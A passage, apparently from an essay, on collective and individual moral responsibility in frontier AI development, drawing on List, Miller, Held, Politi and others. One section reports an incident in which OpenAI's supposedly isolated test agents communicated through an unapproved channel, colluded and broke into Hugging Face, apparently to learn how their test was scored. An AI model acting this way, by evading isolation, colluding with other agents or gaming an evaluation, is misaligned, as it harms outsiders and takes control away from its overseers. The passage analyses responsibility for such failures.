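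Lewis had the opposite fear, that blame for the group would fall on people who did nothing. Virginia Held, whom List quotes, answers that the responsibility of an organised group does not pass automatically to each member, because the group includes a method of decision as well as the members. An engineer who argued against a release is not guilty of it just because she is on the payroll, though a fine on the company may still cost her something. Held's answer does not explain how the company comes to do anything about its fault. A company cannot feel ashamed or put an item on its own agenda, so somebody has to propose the change of rule, and accepting blame means little unless the company gives someone that task.

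### OpenAI in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation that month. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were taking part in a test of their ability to attack computer systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

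If METR is right, the attack was not OpenAI's decision in French's sense, because it did not come through the company's decision structure. OpenAI's own act was running a dangerous test under precautions that failed, and Pettit's conditions apply to that act.

The choice was significant, since a test of this kind can harm outsiders if the agents escape. Control is also easy to establish. OpenAI could have delayed the test, made it smaller or isolated the agents better, and in August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, so it could stop work when it chose to. Understanding is harder to establish. According to the dates in the August report, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably behind the attack a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim went public. So the company cannot have judged the attack while it was happening.

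But List requires only that an agent have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and OpenAI, which ran these agents, could have watched them more closely than almost any outsider. If ignorance excused a company completely, a badly organised lab would be easier to excuse than a well-organised one. OpenAI therefore seems fit to be held responsible for how it ran and monitored the test. Whether it is also to blame depends on whether it took less care than a competent lab would have, which in turn depends on how foreseeable it was that so many agents would act together. The same question arises for the people who designed the precautions, approved the test and ran it.

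List proposes that a powerful organisation working where the stakes are high should receive its charter or licence only after showing that it has procedures which make it fit to be held responsible. He writes that if the ferry company had lacked such procedures, nobody should have allowed it to run ferries. For a lab, this would mean showing, before it runs a test of this kind, that someone will promptly learn what the agents are doing and has the authority to stop them.

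OpenAI also had to answer for access to a Medicare portal, and in October an executive told an Australian hearing that the response had been "not good enough". The executive admitted a fault without saying whose it was. French and List can take this literally, as an officer's admission on behalf of the company, while Miller and Feltes would ask which people shared the duty to respond and jointly failed to do so. Those at the hearing had reason to ask about both the company and the people in it. If particular people ignored a warning, the company's apology does not settle their responsibility, and if the procedure was too slow, the company still has to change it after those people have left.

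## Whether people in rival organisations can be jointly responsible

OpenAI could answer for the July attack as a company because it has officers, rules and a way of making decisions. Frontier AI research as a whole has none of these, so it is not a group agent, and anyone who blames it needs some other account of what its members share. Seumas Miller, who thinks only individual persons can be morally responsible, bases joint responsibility on an end that people pursue together, while Virginia Held bases it on a harm that they could plainly have prevented together. The two approaches give quite different results for AI researchers.

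### Acting together for one end

Miller starts with joint actions, which are sets of individual actions directed at the same outcome, each of which depends on the others. Miller and Feltes give the example of two men lifting a crate onto a truck. Each man lifts his own side, wants the crate on the truck, and lifts because he believes the other will. Miller calls the outcome a collective end, but it is an aim that each man has, not an aim of the pair as a separate entity.

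When two men lift a crate onto a truck together, each is responsible for lifting his side, but not for how the other lifts. Together they are responsible for getting the crate onto the truck. If that outcome is morally significant, perhaps because they are stealing the crate, each is morally responsible for all of it, provided that the other is too. Each man's responsibility depends on the other's because each acted for an end that he expected them to achieve together. Duties can depend on each other in the same way. If two people's jobs require them to achieve something together, each has a duty to do his part, provided that the other has a duty to do his.

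To extend this to large organisations, Miller describes layers of joint action. In a battle, the infantry try to take ground, the tank crews try to destroy the enemy's guns, and the pilots try to cover both. Each group's effort is a joint action with its own end, and all these ends serve the further end of winning. A pilot can therefore share responsibility for a victory with infantrymen he never meets, even if his contribution was minor and indirect. Leaders bear more of the responsibility, and people who were forced to take part bear less. A soldier who fights only to avoid being shot for desertion may not share it, because winning is not one of his ends.

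In *Seumas Miller*, a reply to a paper by Miller, Szigeti (2015) doubts that we need the word "collective" in simple cases. For example, two people are supposed to load a computer onto a truck. If one of them doesn't cooperate, that person is at fault. If neither does, each is at fault for his own refusal, and there is nothing further to blame the pair for. Miller answers that two people who both try but aren't strong enough are collectively responsible for failing. Szigeti finds it unclear why anyone should be responsible for a lack of strength.

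Szigeti is right about failures, but his analysis works less well when the two people succeed in lifting the computer. Suppose they are stealing it. Each lifted only one side, which is not theft by itself. To hold each of them responsible for the theft, we have to mention that he was acting with the other towards the same end. Szigeti's own description includes this, since each person aims to load the computer provided that the other has the same aim. That is close to what Miller means by "joint", and Miller also assigns all the responsibility to individuals, so their disagreement on this point is mainly about wording.

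Szigeti's other objection is stronger. Miller holds that a person can be fully responsible for an outcome even if her contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient for it, but only partially responsible if she was one of a very large number of people who each contributed a tiny amount over a long time. It isn't clear where full responsibility stops. Miller imagines people who each steal a screw from a ship, which then sinks, and people die. If a justified law makes every thief fully liable for the deaths, he suggests, each may be fully morally responsible for them as well. Szigeti replies that each thief is only partially responsible for the deaths but fully responsible for breaking the law, and would be even if nobody else had stolen a screw and the ship had stayed afloat. This seems correct, and it applies to AI. An engineer who skips a required check has broken a rule whatever happens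 next, but the rule cannot make her fully responsible for a later disaster.

Miller could draw the line better with his own idea of a shared end. If a hundred people agree to sink the ship by taking one screw each, every one is a saboteur, and it hardly matters that each did a hundredth of the damage. If they each take a screw to mend their own sheds, independently of one another, they aren't acting together, and the smallness of each theft is a good reason to give each person a small share of the blame. With this amendment, whether people in frontier AI research are jointly responsible depends largely on whether they share an end.

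### A team, a published method and a race

People who train one model together clearly act jointly towards a common end. One group prepares the data, another keeps the computers running, and another teaches the model to follow instructions. Each group has its own end, and all of these serve the common end of producing one working model. Each group also relies on the rest, since clean data is no use without a training run. Many of these people work for the salary, but they can have the common end as well. Only someone who doesn't have it is not part of the joint action, and this may be true of a contractor who labels pictures without knowing what they are for.

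The team is therefore jointly responsible for the model's existence. The account is less helpful on what the model may do, which is what its critics worry about. Miller and Feltes apply joint responsibility to outcomes that people intend or otherwise aim at, and nobody who trains a model wants criminals to shut down a hospital. When Miller and Feltes discuss terrorists, who do aim at deaths, they add foreseeable outcomes only with a "perhaps".

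A modest extension would cover such cases. People who pursue an end together could also be jointly responsible for the risks they knowingly accept in pursuing it. If two men carry a crate down a crowded staircase and knock over a child, it would be strange to call them jointly responsible for moving the crate but not for the injury. On this extension, each team member's responsibility for harm varies with what they could foresee. Someone who prepared data and never saw the safety results is less responsible than the head of the project, even though both wanted the same model.

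Publication connects people more loosely. Suppose a researcher and her co-authors publish a cheaper way to train models, and a rival company uses it to build a model without the tests her own lab would have run. She and her co-authors are jointly responsible for the paper, because research is a joint action. Miller (2011), in *Collective Responsibility, Epistemic Action and Climate Change*, gives the example of a team of scientists trying to discover what causes climate change. But she and the rival's engineers had no shared plan. She didn't write the paper so that they could build this model, and neither side was counting on the other to do its part.

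Many scientists in the same field do have a common end, the growth of knowledge, and publish in the hope that others will build on their work. This may make them jointly responsible for the state of the field's knowledge, including how little is known about the dangers of its methods, but it doesn't make them jointly responsible for every use of that knowledge. Miller says that when other people's actions intervene before an outcome, those who acted earlier may have diminished responsibility for it. Szigeti objects that this seems to make responsibility depend on mere timing. In the case of the published method, however, the researcher's responsibility is smaller because the rival's managers made their own decision, and it would be just as small however soon after publication they made it.

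A researcher who isn't jointly responsible with people in a rival organisation may still have done wrong individually. Szigeti mentions a scientist who tells terrorists about a dangerous discovery, and remarks that she could also have helped them by giving them a lift to the lab. Either way, she does wrong by helping them. Miller and Feltes similarly allow that people who give money to a terrorist group without belonging to it may be culpable even if they aren't part of its joint action. A researcher who knows that a reckless company is waiting for her method cannot excuse herself by saying that she doesn't share its aims.

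People in rival organisations can be jointly responsible for something, even though their employers compete, provided that they are working towards the same end. For example, if researchers at two rival labs publish defences against misuse so that each can improve on the other's and both can adopt the result, they have a collective end and share the credit or blame for how good the defences are. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also acted jointly, since they presumably signed in the belief that many colleagues would do the same.

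Companies that race each other are not jointly responsible, because they have no collective end. If two people are carrying a crate and one gives up, the other is stuck. If one of two companies racing to release the best model gives up, the other is better off, because its plan never depended on its rival's success. Both companies may say they are building advanced AI for everybody's benefit, but using the same words doesn't give them a collective end, just as two prospectors who want the gold in the same valley don't have one if each wants to get there first.

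On Miller's account, then, each company is responsible for its own speed, but the companies are not jointly responsible for the speed of the field. If the heads of two labs agreed to keep their safety tests short, however, they would be jointly responsible for that, as the heads of product and safety were in the hospital case. If the labs negotiated the agreement on pace that the five state legislators want, they would be jointly responsible for keeping to it. It is harder to say whether they have a duty to negotiate one. The joint duties that Miller and Feltes describe come from roles in an institution, and no institution gives rival labs such roles. Miller has also applied his theory to responsibility for dealing with climate change, so he evidently means it to cover people with no common employer. But anyone who claims that the labs have a duty to negotiate must still explain why people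 who do not yet share an end ought to share one.

### Bystanders who could have organised

In one of Held's examples, a few passengers in a subway carriage watch one person beat up another. The passengers are strangers with no leader and no plan. Held says we would hold them responsible for failing to act as a group.

Held attaches conditions to this. An agent must be aware of the nature of what it is doing. Someone who throws an explosive through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he didn't know anybody was home, but someone who rings a doorbell is not responsible if, unknown to him, another person has connected it to a bomb. What needs doing must also be "obvious to the reasonable person", a phrase of Held's quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021). That article blames a group of train passengers for not helping a woman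 during an assault, on the grounds that she obviously needed help, that they could have given it, alone or together, without obvious danger to themselves, and that none of them would have objected.

Held adds that if the passengers are responsible for failing to act, each of them is, though perhaps to very different degrees. She allows that in some cases each person is responsible for not helping to organise the group, but not for failing to do what an organised group would have done.

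AI researchers are in some ways better placed to act together than the passengers were. Stanley Bates objected that Held's groups are not really random, because their members face the same problem and can talk to one another. That is even more true of researchers, who read each other's papers, meet at the same conferences and have had years to talk. Their field is well organised for other purposes, but as Fleisher and Šešelja (2022) point out in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, scientists can belong to all sorts of institutions and still be unorganised with respect to an issue that none of those institutions deals with. Researchers also build the systems that people are warning them about, whereas the passengers had no part in the beating.

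But the subway passengers can see the beating, while a researcher has arguments and test results that colleagues she respects may interpret differently. She has heard that her work might be dangerous, which gives her a reason to look into it but not yet the knowledge that the passengers have. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether researchers should refuse certain experiments, press for longer tests or ask governments to set the pace. Researchers are therefore more like Held's pedestrians, who cannot agree how to help the trapped man, than like her passengers. At most, Held could blame them for having no way to reach a decision.

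Even that may be too much to say of the whole field. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines an injured person under a girder that two people could lift together, and considers different reasons why the only two who know about it don't. If they had no way to communicate, neither is to blame. If one refuses even to consider what they could do together, he is individually responsible for the consequences. But suppose they both consider it and agree that one sudden heave would work, then argue about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies. Petersson thinks the pair may then be responsible as a group, because both thought of the pair as something that could act.

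This is a more useful standard than Held's because it identifies who belongs to the group. Petersson applies it to a country that fails to overthrow a brutal ruler. Shepherds who know nothing of politics are not part of a guilty group, and people who could have persuaded others to revolt are individually responsible for not trying. In AI research, confidentiality may prevent staff at one lab from telling staff at another what an unreleased model can do, and nobody should blame them for failing to act jointly on what they could not share. A researcher who knows of the warnings and won't discuss them is individually responsible for that. Researchers who discussed what they could do together and then gave up over a detail may be responsible as a group. That group is probably a small part of the field.

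People who tried to organise the others raise a different problem. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, changes the subway example so that the attacker is too strong for any one passenger but not for two. One passenger calls the police and asks the others to help her stop the attack, but they look away. The passengers have still failed to act as a group, but she has done nothing wrong, so a group can be responsible without every member bearing some of the blame. We can't leave her out of the group either, because the others should have acted with her.

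Schmid concludes that the passengers are collectively responsible, provided they were jointly aware of the situation as something "we" should deal with. He then says their responsibility passes to whoever refused to take part. This rightly clears the passenger who tried, and a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* whose colleagues ignored the letter. But if the blame always ends up with those who refused, an individualist can reach the same conclusion more simply.

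Schmid also discusses a case from Sara Rachel Chant that is closer to the race between companies. Three gunmen are each aiming at the next, so whoever lowers his gun puts everyone's life at risk. Nearby, a child is dying of thirst, and the gunmen could save the child if each gave the last sip from his flask. Chant holds that none of them is individually responsible for the child's death, but that the three together are. Schmid says the death is their own doing because they chose to threaten each other rather than help the child.

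If the people in the standoff chose to enter it, however, each is responsible for that choice, so individuals are to blame after all. If they did not choose it, the resulting death looks more like a misfortune. Szigeti's *Are individualist accounts of collective responsibility morally deficient?* applies the same two alternatives to collective harm in general. For the labs, this means looking at how each company entered the race and what it has done to get out, and blaming "the race" as well adds nothing.

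### Dividing duties among scientists

Held and Schmid ask whether people who have failed to organise are already to blame. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, asks how scientists who already work together should divide their duties. These scientists have a duty to produce knowledge and a duty to direct their research towards what society needs and values. One person can hardly do all of this well, so Politi assigns both duties to the research group as a whole and lets different members carry out different parts.

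Politi takes the idea of special duties from Kristina Rolin, who compares scientists with people on a beach. Everyone there has a general duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if they all dive in, more of them may drown, so the job goes to the lifeguard. Politi worries that once there is a lifeguard, everyone else will feel they have no responsibility. This happens in research. When a funding body requires projects to consider their effects on society, some labs hire an ethicist or a social scientist to "look after the ethics part" and carry on as before.

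To prevent this, Politi adds what Stephanie Collins calls membership duties. Members without a special task must still check that those who have one are doing it, and act if they aren't. In return, those with special tasks must take account of what the other members tell them.

A frontier lab that has one team make its models more capable and another make them safe has divided its duties in the way Politi describes. This makes sense because looking for dangerous abilities takes skill and time, and people who have spent months building a model are not the best judges of it. Courts separate roles for a similar reason. Miller and Feltes describe detectives who collect the evidence and a jury that decides on guilt, and they stress that keeping these jobs strictly apart serves the aim that detectives and jurors share, of convicting the guilty and only the guilty. A capability researcher can likewise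 leave the testing to others and still share the aim of keeping dangerous models from getting out.

She must still care whether the testing happens. A capability researcher who read the evaluator's report in the hospital case would have known that part of the safety work was missing, and on Politi's account she would have had a duty to raise it. If the lab didn't let her see the report, it made it impossible for her to carry out her duty to check. She can also do more than check, since the person who invented a training method may notice odd behaviour in a model long before the testers receive it. The division is therefore fair if staff outside the safety team can find out what that team has and hasn't done, and if what they say can change the outcome. If the capability team would build and release the same model whatever the safety team found, most of the staff have no real share in the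 duty, and the safety team has a duty it cannot fulfil.

Membership duties also have weaknesses. In a company of several thousand people, everyone can assume that somebody else is checking, and a junior researcher who finds a gap may not dare to mention it to the head of her project. Politi proposes that each team write a policy for its social duties at the start of a project, revise it as people join, and use it to address junior members' lack of power. A lab could also name the person in each team who has to read the safety reports, so that the duty to check isn't spread across too many people.

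Politi designed his theory mainly for research teams, and he admits that it is harder to apply to whole fields. Janet Kourany compares the scientific community to a trade union, which gives workers collective power that none of them has alone. She argues that scientists could control whether a certain kind of research happened by refusing, as a community, to do it. Politi points out that a union has representatives who can speak for its members, and accounts like hers don't explain who would do this for scientists. For a whole specialty, he suggests a shared constitution that sets out what its members owe. Others could at least use it to identify those who ignore it, and then refuse to treat them as representing the field.

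Without some joint arrangement, rival labs cannot divide duties among themselves as a team can. Suppose one company does most of the published safety research, and its competitors say this leaves them free to concentrate on capability. Nobody gave the first company the job of doing safety work for the others, and it cannot test their unreleased models without their permission. None of them has agreed to take over if it stops. Its research may be useful to all of them, but each competitor still has to see to the safety of its own models.

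## What an individual researcher answers for

A capability researcher may read every safety report her lab lets her see and still spend her days speeding up a project she thinks nobody should be running. She did not choose the project and cannot stop it, and the same is true of hundreds of her colleagues. This is the problem of many hands, a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson used in 1980 when writing about government officials. Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing.

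Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign only because outsiders cannot find out who did what, and better records would solve that. The problem is harder when outsiders know everyone's part and each person still has a plausible excuse. Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, discuss such excuses among AI developers, who in their view are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents. They argue that the market has produced workplaces in which developers need not think about their own responsibilities, and that this is morally unjustifiable. Yet the studies they draw on also suggest that developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover. Griffin and colleagues argue that developers lack a strong professional community to which they could submit their choices for ethical scrutiny. An engineer with nobody to consult may offer an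 excuse in good faith, so it is better to examine the excuses than people's motives for giving them.

### "I only built a part"

Suppose an engineer writes software that lets copies of a model message one another. She means it for office work. Another team uses it in a test of the model's hacking ability, and the copies use it to plan a real break-in. She first hears of this on the news. Her defence is that people answer only for what they did and could control. She wrote a messaging system, which harms nobody by itself, and other people combined it with everything else the break-in required.

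A researcher who built only the message system connected to a model shares responsibility for the harm the model does. The lab paid her to build it only because somebody would connect it to a model, and if the model had won a prize, she would have put that on her CV. She can't disown the model's harm if she would claim a part in its success. If building only one part excused her, a company could make any harm blameless by dividing the work into small enough pieces.

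The sound part of the defence concerns her knowledge. Someone is reckless if she knowingly imposes an unjustified risk on others, and negligent if she doesn't know she is doing so but should. If the engineer knew about the test, and knew that nobody was watching the messages, she was reckless to say nothing. If a colleague would have told her about the test had she asked what her software was for, she may have been negligent. If the lab kept the test from her and nothing in her own work hinted at it, her ignorance fully excuses her, and it would do so even if she had built half the system. Even a very small contribution, such as switching off one alarm, can be seriously wrong.

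Labs have good reasons to keep some projects secret from most of their staff, so people are often ignorant through no fault of their own. This secrecy also gives managers more to answer for, since a manager who withholds the facts from an engineer can't expect her to notice the danger.

### "The user decides"

In a small interview study, people gave this excuse even though they had a good cause and no obvious wish to avoid blame. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to detect or prevent human trafficking. They included software developers, researchers, police officers, and people from charities and businesses. The researchers found six of them through professional connections, three through their own searches and five through other interviewees. The interviews, held between October 2025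 and February 2026, lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Do-Ngoc and Carmel then searched the transcripts for places where people justified a choice, and compared these across cases.

L, a technology developer, told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics is a matter for the "applicator" of a technology and not for its builder, because its application is "always unknown from the creator's perspective". E, who works on dark-web investigations, said that after "multiple layers of validation" it is "up to the courts to decide". Both participants had noticed an ethical concern and passed it on to somebody else, which Do-Ngoc and Carmel call displacing responsibility.

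Interviews with fourteen people from a specialised field, some of whom knew one another, can't show how common this is at frontier labs. They also record what people said about their work, which may differ from what they did. But L's reasoning doesn't depend on the field. It is roughly that a builder cannot know how people will use a general tool, that people aren't responsible for what they cannot know, and that in any case the user's free choice comes between the building and the harm.

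Another participant in the same study, N, shows what is wrong with the claim about knowledge. N's organisation made a chatbot for people who may be suffering exploitation, and assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. So the chatbot requires no account, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity, and has a button for leaving quickly. N could not know who would use it or when, but knew enough about what tends to happen to such people to design for it. Similarly, a frontier developer cannot name the criminal who will use its model to attack a hospital, but it tests the model's hacking ability because it expects somebody to try.

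E's faith in the courts has a different weakness. By the time evidence reaches a court, other people have decided which data count as a sign of trafficking and which to ignore. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that such early choices, built into the software, shape what everyone later in the process can know. Users of a frontier model are in a similar position when they rely on the developer's account of what it can do. The philosopher Heather Douglas holds that scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong before they make a claim, and demand stronger evidence where an error would do more damage. This applies to an evaluator who reports that a model cannot help with a long attack. She can hardly say that the decision is the user's if the user will base it on her report.

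Some harms involve no bad decision by any user. A search engine that learns from a person's earlier searches may show someone who distrusts vaccines more and more reasons to distrust them, while working as its designers intended. Other cases have no user in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during the company's own test, so nobody could blame a customer.

Still, L was partly right. A criminal who attacks a hospital is fully to blame for it, whatever the developer did. If the developer foresaw that kind of attack, took reasonable precautions, and released a model whose benefits justified the remaining risk, its engineers are not to blame when somebody gets around the precautions. But this holds only if they did foresee that kind of attack, which L's argument was meant to excuse them from doing.

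### "My employer decides"

A researcher has no authority to release a model, but her company does. If companies can themselves be responsible, as List and Pettit think, she may feel that the blame already falls on her company.

A researcher has to answer for her own contribution, which she controls, rather than for the release. The company has the authority to decide on the release, but that doesn't make it right for her to carry out whatever it decides. A finance director's authority over the accounts doesn't excuse an accountant who hides a debt. Arthur Applbaum, whose work on adversarial professions Griffin and colleagues use, doubted that a professional role can ordinarily permit what would be wrong without it.

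A researcher is also freer than many people who say they were following orders. A soldier who will be shot for desertion has a much better excuse than an engineer whom several companies would like to hire. But some researchers are freer than others. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) point out that people early in their careers work under strong constraints, and that international students may risk more by protesting than local students do. A senior scientist with savings and a reputation has less to fear, and more people will listen to her.

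Much of the excuse still holds. No lab could function if several thousand employees each claimed a veto, and a person who sees a tenth of the evidence is often right to trust colleagues who see the rest. But she needs grounds for that trust. In the invented hospital case, the evaluator could reasonably leave the decision to the release committee as long as she believed its members would notice a missing test. Once she knew that the committee's rule covered only dangerous findings, she could no longer assume they would deal with the gap. She could then have written to the head of safety, asked for more time, or refused to put her name to the report, all without resigning.

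Some people do try and fail, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel rightly treat them separately. One of their participants, D, was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea. D concluded that responsible development required long contact with the people who would use the tool or feel its effects, but the fellowship that paid for the work did not provide the money, connections or mandate for this. D lost motivation and the prototype remained unfinished. Unlike L, who left the ethical judgement to somebody else from the start, D can truthfully say that others controlled the outcome.

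### "Someone else would do it"

Researchers find this excuse the hardest to answer because its factual premise is often true. If one person leaves, the lab hires another who is nearly as good, and the model comes out on the same day. According to the argument, an outcome can't make an act wrong if the act did nothing to change that outcome.

Suppose a lab has 200 specialists who can run its largest training projects. If one leaves, her colleagues cover for her and the lab replaces her within weeks, without delay to any project. If 100 leave together, the lab cannot replace them for half a year, because few people have the skills and it can train only so many newcomers at once. Each of the 100 can truthfully say that leaving alone would change nothing. It does not follow that the staff have no power over the project, because the 100 could delay it by six months if they left together.

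The example proves that the members' individual excuses don't together excuse the group, but not that any one member ought to resign. If the other 99 will stay whatever she does, her resignation won't delay the model at all, even though all hundred resigning together would. Nor does the example prove that a delay would be good. That depends on what the lab does with the six months, what its rivals do meanwhile, and who leaves, since the people most willing to resign over safety may be the ones most likely to object to a dangerous release.

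Usually, though, she doesn't know what the others will do. Suppose that the lab can absorb up to nine vacancies without delay, but every tenth vacancy delays its work by 18 days. A hundred departures then cause a delay of 180 days. If she knows that some colleagues are leaving but has no idea how many, her departure has roughly a one-in-ten chance of completing a group of ten. Her expected contribution to the delay is then 1.8 days, the same as an equal share of the delay caused by the hundred departures. If she knows that nobody else is leaving, her expected contribution is zero, because her departure can't complete a group of ten.

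What a researcher should do therefore depends a great deal on what her colleagues intend, and she can ask them. Philosophers speak of a duty to collectivise, meaning an individual's duty to take steps towards forming a group that can do what no one can do alone. A researcher who says that her leaving would change nothing, but has never raised the subject with her colleagues, is excusing herself on the unchecked assumption that she would be acting alone.

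The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is open to doubt even for a researcher acting alone. Labs try to hire the best applicant, so the fact that they chose her is some evidence that the next candidate would have done the job less well. The very high salaries also suggest that good replacements are scarce. If the work is harmful, her talent makes it more so, but nobody knows by how much, so it would be unwise to rest the whole case against the excuse on this point.

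A better reply is that replaceability doesn't make wrong work right. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver in mind. By the test that Porter and colleagues suggest, his driving was a cause of the escape whether or not someone else was available. Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, out of work and with a family to support, who is offered a job at a laboratory developing chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that a theory which simply tells George to accept the job ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

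The fact that someone else would do a researcher's work affects how much good she would do by leaving, but it doesn't settle whether the work is permissible. A researcher who thinks the work is permissible can explain that she stays because leaving would be a pointless sacrifice, but one who thinks the work is wrong needs a different argument for staying.

### Complicity and implication

When the excuses fail, the usual charge against a researcher is complicity, which is a blameworthy contribution to a wrong that others carry out. An accuser has to show that somebody else did wrong, that the researcher contributed to it, and that she knew or should have known what she was contributing to. In a dispute about frontier AI, the accuser may fail to show the first of these. If a company is entitled to train its next model, its staff are not complicit when they help, so a critic must first show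 that the company is doing wrong.

The literary scholar Michael Rothberg uses the term "implicated subjects" for people who are connected with a harm more loosely than this. They contribute to a harmful system, inherit it or benefit from it, but they neither started it nor control it. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia apply the idea to AI researchers and weapons. They write that the US Department of Defense has funded AI research since the 1960s, and that researchers have gained grants, high salaries, travel and status from a field that military money helped to build. They cite a study of the department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral shelter while still enlisting them in a military agenda. A researcher who improves object recognition in photographs may have no contact with the military and may later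 learn that an army uses her method to choose targets.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia use implication to describe where a person stands in relation to a harm. They want it to lead the researcher to consider what she contributes and what she could change, for example by refusing military money or joining others who do, rather than to make her feel guilty. She could rebut a charge of complicity by showing that she had no way of knowing about the army, but this wouldn't rebut implication, which doesn't depend on her knowledge.

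This makes implication easier to accept but also weaker. It covers an enormous number of people, probably including anyone whose pension fund holds shares in a large technology company. And if implication carries no blame, it is unclear what is wrong with someone who admits she is implicated and does nothing about it. The most promising answer is that she becomes blameworthy later, when she refuses to examine her position or ignores something useful she could easily do.

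At a frontier lab, the idea fits an accountant or a cook, or a professor whose published method the lab uses, but it understates the responsibility of the people who train the models. They do the work as well as benefit from it, so if the work is wrong, they contribute to the wrong directly and knowingly. The weapons that Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia discuss have also already killed people, while much of the argument about frontier AI concerns a risk of future catastrophe, so a researcher would mostly be implicated in taking a risk with other people's lives.

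Researchers also have forward-looking responsibilities, which apply even when no one is accused of wrongdoing. They understand the technology better than almost anyone, some of them advise governments, and their design choices influence how people behave when using a system. Someone who can foresee a harm and is well placed to prevent it has more reason to act than someone who can do neither. This applies most strongly to AI experts as a profession, because one expert alone can often influence very little. But the more society leaves the steering of AI to experts, the less everyone else decides, and an expert's view of which risks are worth taking is no better than a nurse's or a farmer's. A large part of a researcher's duty is therefore to tell other people what she knows, early and clearly enough for them to take part in the decisions.

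### Whether to work at a frontier lab at all

People who agree that AI could be catastrophic give young engineers conflicting advice about working at the companies that build it. Some tell them never to take a job there. They argue that a frontier lab mainly produces faster progress towards machines more capable than people, that no lab has a workable method for controlling such machines, and that anyone who speeds up the work therefore brings disaster closer. Most of those on the other side accept much of this and also advise against jobs whose main effect is acceleration, but they disagree with the first group about safety jobs.

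Those who oppose taking even a safety job say the lab will turn the results to its own use. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began as a way to make the models behave as intended, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A lab can treat a test for dangerous abilities as a target and train the next model to do better on it. Good safety research may also reassure the public and the staff, and so help the company to continue. A newcomer who wants to change the company from inside has little influence over its pace. She may hope to raise the alarm at the critical moment, but labs show their most sensitive information to senior people, and there may never be one clear moment. After she has spoken out once, her employer will probably keep her away from anything important. She also spends every day among colleagues who think the work is fine.

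The defenders reply that a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Somebody has to protect models from thieves, test them for dangerous abilities and write the rules for releasing them. Much of this is easier or only possible inside the company, where researchers have access to the newest models, the computing power and the people who built the models. The defenders don't claim that the decision is easy. Being paid in shares over several years makes it harder to leave at the right time. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Government institutes, universities and independent testing organisations now offer more alternatives than before.

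Taken literally, "never" is too strong. An engineer who stops criminals from stealing a model does very little to speed up the next one, and it is hard to see whom she harms. But a strict rule might still produce better decisions than case-by-case judgement, just as someone who has trouble with drink may do better with none than with a little. People judge badly when their income depends on the answer, and almost everyone who takes a job at a lab will be able to describe it as a safety job.

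But if everyone who is worried about AI followed the rule, only people who aren't worried would be left to run the tests. If a bad result can delay or stop a release, it matters very much who runs the tests, and a careful person has a good reason to take the job. If the company will release the model anyway, she lends it her reputation and gets nothing in return. She can find out which is true by asking what happened the last time an evaluator found something serious. She should also decide before she starts what would make her leave, and tell a friend who doesn't work there.

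### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts quoted in South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He was hopeful about agreements between American labs to control the pace of development, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

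He also asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Addressing many replaceable people at once was sensible, because together they have a power that he did not have alone.

According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses before he left and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Both sides of the dispute about employment would have told him to stop doing pretraining, which does little besides make the next model more capable, but they would have disagreed about the safety role.

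His accusation was more limited than the headlines suggested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, but he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. His posts are therefore evidence of what people inside the companies believed and feared, but not of any particular breach.

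Several colleagues confirmed that part of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied "Jacob is correct here" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

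Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers continue despite the danger, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". He said he does safety research there because he hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely.

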